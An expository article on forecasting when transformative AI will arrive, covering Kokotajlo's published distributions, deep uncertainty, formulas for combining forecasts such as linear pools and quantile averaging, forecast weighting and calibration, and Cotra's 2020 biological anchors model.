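# Forecasting when a transformative technology will arrive by combining several untested models

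## Forecasting a date when no model has been tested

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which a technology might reach a defined milestone. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Many recent ones concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society or the rate of technical progress on a historic scale. Nobody has a tested model of when it will arrive, so forecasters build several rough models, weight them by judgement and adjust the result. This produces a blended forecast, a single distribution made from several models or several people's opinions. People who forecast energy technology and quantum computing face similar problems, in some cases with better tested methods.

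### One distribution and the numbers people quote from it

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes probability distributions for when AI will reach several levels of ability. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, reproduces one from early 2026 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Its mode, or most likely date, is 2028, and Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median, with even odds of arrival before or after it, is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

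The distribution of arrival dates is lopsided. Because the technology has not arrived yet, it can arrive only a few years before the median date, but it can arrive many decades after it. The probability is therefore concentrated in the next few years and declines slowly after that.

Someone who hears only the most likely year, 2028, may expect the technology to arrive then, although Kokotajlo put the chance of a later date at 73%. The median, 2030, doesn't show that half the probability falls within about four years while the other half is spread over decades. Ord suspects that almost everyone would understand "four years" as "between three and five". The interval, "from 2027 to after 2050", sounds as if Kokotajlo had little idea of the date, but he put well over half of his probability on the years before 2033.

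That last figure comes from Ord, who divides the distribution by US presidential term. The right-hand column below is calculated from his numbers by dividing each term's share by the probability remaining when the term begins.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if AI has not reached the milestone before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
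| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | |

The right-hand column rises and then falls. If the milestone had not arrived by January 2033, someone holding this forecast should think arrival in the next four years less likely than arrival in the previous four had seemed, presumably because the fast routes to it would have failed by then. A forecast of a single year would not show this pattern. A planner who assumed the most likely term would, by Kokotajlo's numbers, have a 65% chance of being wrong.

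Forecasters also revise the years they quote. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. The early-2026 distribution is no longer his view either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of that milestone before 2029. His headline year therefore went from 2027 to about 2030 and back again, though the milestones are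 not quite the same. The early-2026 interval covers all of those years, with 2027 as its lower bound.

### How the milestone moves the date

Kokotajlo was forecasting when a capability would first exist, which might happen inside the company that built it without anyone outside knowing. Other forecasters date other events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Language models drafted most of this review, published by the policy research organisation RAND, and the researchers then checked it.

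Decades can separate these. When American factories took up electric power, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. (Software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lags are a poor guide to the size of the new ones.)

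Forecasts can vary with the definition and wording of the milestone, even within one group of respondents. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues read the second milestone as requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability, which may account for much of the gap. They also report that framing the same definition differently can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

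Forecasts from different people can also differ because they are for different events. Forethought gives a median of 2045 for Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, and 2032 for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil was dating the full automation of remote work, while Patel was dating AI that learns on the job as easily as a human does in any white-collar role. We can't tell from the medians alone how much of the 13-year gap is disagreement about AI.

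Even with a definition, it can be unclear whether the event has happened. Ord expects that even after AI has crossed people's own threshold, they may have trouble naming the year it did so, and notes that an article in *Nature* had already argued that current systems count as AGI.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. Knight observed that a business that knows the odds and runs enough ventures can convert its losses into a fixed cost, even though it cannot predict which ventures will fail. Insurance works this way. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

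The arrival of transformative AI is uncertain in Knight's sense. There is no set of earlier arrivals from which to compute a frequency.

Even in such cases, Knight wrote, a person with a single decision to make puts an opinion into the form of a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and then feels towards it as towards any other probability. Whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how the person acts in that one case. Kokotajlo's 27% is a fraction of this kind. He can bet on it or plan his life around it, just as he could with an actuary's 27%, but he has no table of past cases to show where it came from.

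Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, use a broader term. They speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the right conceptual models of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the variables and parameters in those models;
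3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight was concerned with missing probabilities. This definition also covers missing models and contested values. It counts disagreement as uncertainty too, so a question can be deeply uncertain even when everyone involved feels sure.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive meet the first two conditions. Researchers disagree about the model, since some think larger versions of existing systems will be enough and others think someone must first invent a different approach. Among researchers who use a model that compares AI with the human brain's computing power, estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what one measures and how. The third condition matters more for deciding what to do about a date than for estimating it.

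Lempert and colleagues recommend a way to make decisions without an agreed forecast. They warn that a policy optimised for a "best guess" may fail if something surprising happens. They would instead use computers to test near-term actions on hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for actions that do reasonably well in most of them. Forecasters who blend models instead assign a probability to each one and use those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the forecasts. This helps a planner who has to weigh early arrival against late arrival, but it also makes a disagreement over models look like known odds, which causes many of the problems that blended forecasts can have.

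### What a test would take

Those odds would need the kind of testing that weather forecasts get. To test a weather service, one can take every day for which it gave a 70% chance of rain and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 70% of those days, the service is calibrated at that level, and one can repeat the count for its 10% days, its 20% days and so on. A model is validated when people have checked its past forecasts, with their stated error ranges, against many outcomes in this way. The check also helps the service correct its forecasts. If it rained on only half of the 70% days, the service knows that it overstated the chance of rain on those days and by roughly how much.

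Sarma and colleagues point out that weather forecasting has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement to draw on. They place AGI forecasting closer to early climate projection or pandemic preparedness, where the relevant events are too rare to give regular feedback. There are no resolved forecasts for AGI, because the event happens only once and has not happened yet.

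The milestone's arrival would also be only weak evidence about which forecasting method is better. If one forecaster had put 10% on the year in which it arrives and another had put 5%, the outcome would favour the first by two to one. A weather service that gave twice its rival's probability to whatever happened each day would be ahead by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to one, after ten days. The AI forecaster gets one such comparison, and it comes after the decisions that the forecast was supposed to inform.

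Forecasters can test some parts of a model separately. For example, the computation used to train leading AI systems has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and forecasters can compare their projections of that growth with new data every year. They usually can't test the last link, from the growing quantity to the milestone. Sarma and colleagues point out that models based on the brain assume a mapping from brain-equivalent computation to AGI that nobody has demonstrated. A hindcast, in which a method forecasts past outcomes using only data available before them, can't test this link either, because AGI has not yet arrived.

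One can also test the forecaster. Knight noticed that even when events can't be grouped, one can group a given person's decisions and find some regularity in them. Forecasting platforms do roughly this. The pooled predictions on Metaculus, a site where people forecast thousands of questions, have a good calibration record on short-term, well-specified questions. But Sarma and colleagues caution that calibration on questions like next year's benchmark scores does not guarantee calibration on a vague event that may be decades away.

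### The usual practice in four steps

Without a validated model, forecasters use explicit but untested rules to estimate a date, with some inputs set by judgement. These rules can be called intuitive models. Forecasting with them has four steps, most of which are illustrated by the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts.

The forecaster begins by building several rough models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used three methods to estimate how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the methods) an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is AI for which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original method relied on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a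 given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added one method based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and another based on revenue. They wanted alternatives because it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons will steepen.

Next come the inputs. Stripped down to a plain exponential trend, a time-horizon model is a single line:

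waiting time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Evaluators can measure the present horizon, but the doubling time is an estimate from recent data, and the required horizon is entirely a judgement. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months and Lifland four and a half from the same data. Both had earlier used five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic had released that February. In the plain formula, dividing the requirement by three removes log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.6, doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling. Shortening the doubling time from five and a half months to four cuts the whole wait by 27%.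 The group's actual model is more complicated, so these figures only show how sensitive the date is to each input. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update because of these changes and new data.

The forecaster then weights the outputs. Several formulas exist for combining distributions, but the forecaster must again use judgement to choose the weights, because no record shows which model deserves more trust. The August update calls the engineers' speed-up its authors' favourite method, a reasoned preference that nobody has yet been able to score.

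Finally, the forecaster adjusts for whatever the models leave out to reach an all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025, for example, two versions of a model from Eli Lifland's group gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a close relative of the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he put some weight on the framework being poor or missing factors, and some on other approaches that pointed to later dates. His adjustment added two to three years to a forecast wait of two to three years.

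### Whether to publish such models

Practitioners argue that the date is worth forecasting because decisions depend on it. They say any forecast that accounts for every significant factor will need some quantities that nobody has measured, so the forecaster has to estimate them by intuition. They prefer publishing these estimates as numbers in a model to announcing a year with a vague justification, because a reader who disagrees with one number can replace it and see how far the date moves. They add that intelligence analysts and prediction market traders also rely on intuitive estimates, and that people find the results useful.

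Intuition does seem unavoidable, at least for now. Openness also helps, but only if other people check the models. The *AI 2027* forecasters corrected their timelines model within months of publishing it. Across the field, however, Sarma and colleagues find that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or test other assumptions.

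Critics worry that many pages of parameters and simulations can persuade readers who never open the model that a date rests on serious research when it rests on a handful of guesses. If a single assumption about the shape of the trend largely determines the date, running thousands of simulations over the remaining inputs makes the forecast look more rigorous but adds very little information. These critics want modellers to state the dominant assumptions at the top and to include perturbation tests, changing one assumption at a time and reporting how the date moves. The press coverage of *AI 2027* gives them some support. Forethought recalls that many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, though its authors had meant it as an illustrative scenario.

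A more radical objection is that intuitions about AGI deserve little trust, because intuition becomes reliable through feedback and people who forecast AGI get hardly any. On this view, a forecaster who hesitates between 40 and 50 for some input, and has no reason to prefer either, should carry the whole range through the calculation and report a range of medians instead of picking 45. Putting wide error bars around one central estimate does not answer the objection, because the central estimate itself lacks support. Defenders reply that forecasters have done tolerably well on increasingly unprecedented events, and that a person who declines to name a median has not given a probability. The dispute depends on how far skill at ordinary forecasting questions carries over to this one, which no one has measured. Reporting a range of medians also makes planning harder, because a planner who has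 to split a budget between early and late arrival must guess how to weight the two if the forecaster does not supply weights.

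## Ways of combining several forecasts

A planner who has several forecasts and a weight for each needs a formula to combine them into one distribution. Three formulas are common. In each, w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of forecast i, and the weights add up to 1.

A mixture, or linear pool, averages probabilities. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is the chance that forecast i gives to arrival by date t, then the combined chance is

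F(t) = w<sub>1</sub>F<sub>1</sub>(t) + w<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + w<sub>n</sub>F<sub>n</sub>(t)

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 80% becomes 4, meaning four to one on. The formula raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

combined odds = odds<sub>1</sub><sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × odds<sub>2</sub><sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × odds<sub>n</sub><sup>w<sub>n</sub></sup>

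The combined probability is then odds ÷ (1 + odds).

Quantile averaging works on dates. If Q<sub>i</sub>(p) is the date by which forecast i gives a chance p of arrival, then

Q(p) = w<sub>1</sub>Q<sub>1</sub>(p) + w<sub>2</sub>Q<sub>2</sub>(p) + … + w<sub>n</sub>Q<sub>n</sub>(p)

Anyone who averages a group's medians, and then averages the two ends of their intervals, is averaging quantiles.

### Two forecasts twenty years apart

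Suppose one forecaster expects a technology in 2030 and another expects it in 2050. Both state a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years, so each is about 95% sure of the date to within four years. With equal weights, the three formulas give these results:

| Formula | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of arrival between 2036 and 2044 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
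| Mixture | 2040 | 10.2 years | 2028 to 2052 | 0.1% |
| Quantile averaging | 2040 | 2 years | 2037 to 2043 | 95% |
| Geometric mean of odds, date by date | 2040 | 0.7 years | 2039 to 2041 | nearly 100% |

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives the formula for the spread of an equal mixture of two forecasts. The variance is the average of the two forecasts' variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means. For forecasts with means of 2030 and 2050 and an average variance of 4, the mixture's variance is 4 + 400/4 = 104, so its standard deviation is the square root of 104, about 10.2 years. Almost all of the spread comes from the disagreement between the forecasts. The mixture's mean of 2040 is misleading because the distribution has one hump around 2030, another around 2050 and practically nothing in between.

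Quantile averaging puts its single peak in that gap, at 2040, even though the forecaster who expects 2030 gives a chance of only about one in 3.5 million that the technology arrives after 2040, and the other gives the same chance that it arrives before then. Cooke proves that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the forecasts are, so the standard deviation would still be 2 years if the two forecasters disagreed by a century. The geometric mean of odds does even worse here because it is narrower than either of the original forecasts.

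A small change in the weights can move the mixture's median across the gap between the early and late forecasts, because so little probability lies there. Reducing the weight on the early forecast from 55% to 45% moves the median from about 2033 to about 2047, but moves the mean by only two years. Nobody can defend a choice between those two weights for untested models, so readers should look at the whole distribution and treat its median as nearly arbitrary.

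The right formula depends on why the forecasts differ. If they come from rival models and one of them is roughly right, the technology will arrive near 2030 or near 2050, and the mixture represents that. If they are two noisy readings of the same quantity, like two thermometers in one room, the truth may well lie in between, which is where quantile averaging puts it. But two forecasters whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 years would almost never differ by 20 years. The gap is evidence that at least one of them stated far too narrow a range, and quantile averaging ignores that evidence.

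Cooke also tested the formulas on 49 studies in which 530 experts had given ranges for 580 quantities whose true values could be checked. The quantile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy, at the 5% level, in 28 of the 49 studies. The equal-weight mixtures failed in 2, about as many as chance alone would produce. But the mixtures gave wider, less informative ranges, scoring 0.49 on Cooke's measure of informativeness against 1.03 for the quantile averages.

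*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* makes a case for averaging quantiles. It shows that the quantile average has the same mean as the mixture but always a lower variance. That helps when the mixture is too wide, and the paper argues that the quantile average can sometimes be the better forecast even when the mixture is already too narrow. It draws on forecasts of American economic growth and inflation, on which professional forecasters disagree much less, relative to their stated uncertainty, than the two people in the example.

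### Combining the chances of one event

Often the question is simply whether something will happen by a given year. Suppose three models give chances of 80%, 40% and 5% that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, and the forecaster weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture gives

0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 53%

The corresponding odds are 4, 0.67 and 0.053. Raising them to the powers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and multiplying the results gives odds of 0.98, a probability of about 50%. A difference of three percentage points would rarely change a decision.

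The difference grows when one forecast is extreme. If the lowest forecast were 0.5% instead of 5%, the mixture would still be 52%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 38%. At 0.05%, it would fall to 28%. At zero, it would be zero whatever the other two forecasts were, even though the model that gave the zero has only a fifth of the weight.

People who prefer the geometric mean see this sensitivity as an advantage, since an informed source wouldn't give such a low figure without a good reason. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that an unreliable source can then move the result arbitrarily far. It also shows that the formula can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, such as arrival before 2035, arrival between 2035 and 2050, and arrival later or never. Three experts each give 50% to a different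 event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds then gives about 32.5% for each event, for a total of about 97%. The three figures can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the chance of arrival before 2035 depends on whether anyone asked about the later periods. The mixture gives a third to each event, so its figures already add up to 100%.

Readers of the essay replied that the choice is empirical, and that averaging log odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds) had beaten averaging probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. One of them built a simulation in which all the forecasters watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a formula that favours extreme answers does better. Timeline models differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI needs,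 not in how recent their evidence is. This is closer to the situation assumed in the essay's argument for the mixture, where one model is roughly right and nobody knows which.

Both formulas also keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose two experts start from an even chance, collect separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event, which together makes nine to one, so the combined probability should be 10%. If both had started from 10% and moved up to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Combining forecasts properly therefore requires knowing where the forecasters started and how much of their evidence they share.

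### Shared error

Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. Forecasts made from the same data or with the same assumptions tend to err in the same direction, and then there is less to cancel. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times that of a single forecast. Independent forecasts would reach the same precision with a smaller number:

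equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three forecasts with r = 0.7 are therefore equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 independent ones. If each forecast is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of three is typically wrong by 5.8 years if they are independent, but by 8.9 years with this correlation. Adding more forecasts hardly helps, because the equivalent number approaches 1 ÷ r as n grows. With r = 0.7, a thousand forecasts are equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

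Each forecast's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the forecasts share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the separate parts but not the shared part, which limits how much averaging can help. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and concluded that the value of an additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources depend on one another.

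Measuring r, the correlation between the models' errors, requires a record of past errors, which timeline models don't have. A forecaster can only list what the models have in common. The AI Futures Project's three methods of August 2026 all rely on effective compute, so a mistake about how fast it will grow would presumably shift all three dates together. Agreement between such methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

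The choice of r matters most when the forecaster treats the models as noisy estimates of one date and lets the combined range narrow with each added model. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a formula for this that allows for correlation, and finds the result quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Applied to the forecasts centred on 2030 and 2050, the formula gives 2040 with a standard deviation of 1.4 years if the errors are independent and 1.8 years if r = 0.7. Both ranges are narrower than those of the original forecasts, even though the forecasts contradict each other. The formula assumes the stated error ranges are correct, so it can't adjust for the contradiction, which shows that they can't both be.

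A mixture never becomes narrower just because the forecasts agree. Mixing three identical forecasts gives the same forecast, however many assumptions they share. But if every model relies on the same wrong assumption, the mixture will be narrow and wrong too.

### Where weights come from

In fields with a track record, forecasters can calculate the weights from past errors. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, did this with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Their simplest method weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. If one method has had a mean squared error of 1 and another 4, they get weights of 80% and 20%. Provided the errors are uncorrelated, the combination has an expected mean squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the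 better method alone and 1.25 for a plain average.

In practice, plain averages have done much better than this calculation suggests. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and reports that equal weights often beat weights estimated by more sophisticated methods. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which covered 1,001 time series, a simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the fourth, which covered 100,000, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly data.

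The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. When the best possible weights are close to equal, finding them gains little, and a forecaster with a short record may lose more by misestimating them. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* reports that the estimated weights for four well-known forecasters of American national income were so unstable that it recommends a simple average. Weights also go out of date when the thing being forecast starts to behave differently.

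The finding has exceptions, because estimated weights can help when there is enough data to estimate them from. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two were more accurate than the simple average. According to Wang and colleagues, the method that came second in the 100,000-series competition learned from the whole collection which weights suited which kind of series. In Cooke's 49 studies, mixtures that weighted experts by their answers to test questions were about as informative as quantile averages and failed the accuracy test only 3 times. However, the same test questions were used to set the weights and to score the results, which makes the method look better than it would on new questions.

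The lack of track records for timeline models is only a weak argument for weighting them equally. Most of the evidence on equal weights compares them with weights estimated from noisy records. A forecaster who gives one of two models a 60% weight because its assumptions seem more plausible is relying on judgement instead. Forecasting competitions don't show whether that judgement is better or worse than an even split.

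Equal weighting also depends on how one counts the models. Suppose a forecaster has one model based on economic growth and three variants of a model based on computing power. Equal weights give the computing-power approach 75% of the total only because it has three variants. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.7 with one another and none with the growth model's, the three together carry as much information as 1.25 independent models. The weights that minimise the expected squared error are then 56% for the three together and 44% for the growth model. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to average similar forecasts in groups before combining the groups.

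### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is a way of updating the weights as evidence comes in. The forecaster starts with a probability that each model is the true one. After each observation,

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what was observed

and the forecaster rescales the weights to add up to 1. The combined forecast is the mixture with these weights. A model that gave twice as much probability as its rival to what happened doubles its weight relative to that rival.

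The weights can be read as probabilities only if one of the models in the set is true, because they add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of these". Wang and colleagues count this as a drawback. With enough data, nearly all of the weight ends up on a single model. This is the right outcome if the set includes the true model, but if every model is wrong, the weight goes to the least wrong one and the combined forecast becomes as confident as that model. In 2025, Eli Lifland informally left room for models nobody had written down by giving a later date that allowed for his group's framework being poor.

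Timeline forecasts have the opposite problem, too little data. If none of the events on which the models disagree has resolved, every model gave the same probability to everything observed so far. The formula then multiplies all the weights by the same number, and rescaling them to sum to 100% cancels the change. A forecaster who began with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% ends with the same weights, and calling them "Bayesian" adds nothing to those original judgements.

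Waiting provides some evidence about which forecast is better, but most of it comes only as the early forecast's likely dates pass, which is too late for anyone who had to prepare for them. If the two forecasts centred on 2030 and 2050 start with equal weights and the technology has not arrived by 2026, the early forecast keeps 49% of the weight, because it gave little chance to so early a date. Its weight falls to 33% if 2030 passes without an arrival and to 2% if 2034 does.

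Scoring the models on their forecasts of next year's growth in training computation would change their weights sooner, but it would not test the link from computation to the milestone, which is usually where the models differ.

Other methods choose weights by how well the whole mixture would have predicted past outcomes, without assuming that any model is true. Wang and colleagues note that these methods need a long record and do poorly with a short one, both in simulations and on real data.

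### Why a mixture of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. Such a mixture is underconfident because it spreads its probability too widely.

When two forecasters reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, averaging their forecasts ignores the extra support that their agreement provides. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters look at separate evidence and each give either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, so it rains on 80% of the days when the first gives 80%, and the same holds for the second. When both give 80%, the average is also 80%. But each has found evidence of four to one in favour of rain, and because the evidence is separate, the combined evidence is sixteen to one, so it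 rains on 94% of those days.

The same holds for forecasts of dates. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Stephen Hora that a mixture of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. By the variance formula, a mixture adds the disagreement between forecasters to their individual uncertainty, so it will be too wide if each forecaster's range already covers that forecaster's errors.

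Ranjan and Gneiting correct the mixture by passing it through a curve that pushes probabilities away from 50%. They use the cumulative beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When both are 1, the curve leaves the mixture unchanged. In the rain example, setting both to 3 turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, almost exactly the right correction.

Real forecasters, however, are often overconfident, and then the extra width of a mixture can be useful. Only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's data would individually have passed the accuracy test at the 5% level, yet the equal-weight mixtures passed in 47 of 49 studies, because disagreement between experts made up for ranges that were too narrow. Wang and colleagues report, though, that a mixture of overconfident experts with similar views can remain overconfident. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*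 finds that mixtures drift towards underconfidence as the experts' central estimates spread apart. To correct this, it proposes removing the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before mixing.

A blended timeline forecast is therefore likely to be too narrow if its models share a wrong assumption or each understates its own uncertainty, and too wide if they are individually sound and draw on separate evidence. Weather forecasters can check their records to see which applies. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta curve to forecasts of when a weather event will happen, which have the same mathematical form as a timeline forecast. It notes that α, β and the weights have to come from training data.

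Algebra shows that disagreement among forecasts always widens their mixture and that shared error limits how much averaging can help, even when there is only one date to forecast. The empirical results transfer less well, because they depend on the size and overlap of the forecasters' errors in series where the future mostly resembled the past. Someone forecasting the arrival of transformative AI could borrow the correction α = 3 from a case where it worked, but it would make the forecast worse if the models in the mixture were already overconfident.

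## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast, 2020

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody could afford that much. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. She made six estimates of the computation, each "anchored" to a quantity in biology, and combined them in a mixture weighted by judgement. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

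In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that her milestone was AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, raising growth from 3% a year to 30%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the method is appealing because, if computation is a key bottleneck on AI progress, forecasters can work with a quantity that people measure.

### Six estimates of the computation needed

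Cotra measures computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> of them. Cotra's estimates for a transformative system differ so widely that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Three of the six start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra took this to be about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second and assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as much. Judging by existing neural networks, a system of that size would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training computation is then

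training FLOP = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

F is the computation per second of the system's experience and P is the number of parameters. KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples, with K and α fitted to existing systems. Since α is about 0.8, a system with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether the system did well. For example, feedback is immediate when predicting the next word of a text but may take years when learning to run a company.

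Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided this span into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000, and treated each as a separate hypothesis. The short range has a median of 32 seconds and leads to a median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion training examples.

The human lifetime anchor omits this calculation. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for 32 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", to account for AI systems learning less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training text was already equivalent to about 100 lifetimes of reading.

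For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since evolution tested each genome over a whole generation. She doubted this anchor because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By the same logic, a system able to learn new video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed it.

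The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons appeared. Cotra estimated it by multiplying 10<sup>21</sup> nematodes (tiny worms) by 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second each and by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Some of the distributions gave a fair chance that a 2019 training run would already have been enough. Cotra thought a company would have noticed if so, so she set the probability below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to zero and reduced it on a sliding scale up to 10<sup>27</sup>. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and she accounted for this when weighting the distributions.

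| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | Brain's computation to age 32, times 1,000 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
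| Neural network, long horizon | H from 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | | 10% |

(The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but its stated width and median both imply 1.7 weeks.)

Cotra set the weights from the top down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, because AI had matched some animal abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution had used. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say a third. She wrote that the rest of the split depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

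A mixture suits the anchors because they are rival accounts of what training requires. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's main criticism of a draft in April 2020 was its "ecumenical" approach of giving each anchor some weight. A reader there raised the alternative of weighting estimates by the inverse of their variance, which would produce a much narrower range even though the anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude.

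The weights are also symmetrical around the medium-horizon anchor, with 35% on the anchors below it and 35% on the anchors above it and "none of these" combined. The mixture's median therefore falls close to that anchor's median, and the outer anchors mostly affect the tails.

### From computation to a date

Cotra then projected three trends: the price of computation, how much a developer would spend on one training run, and the efficiency of training methods. She started with 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed this would double about every two and a half years.

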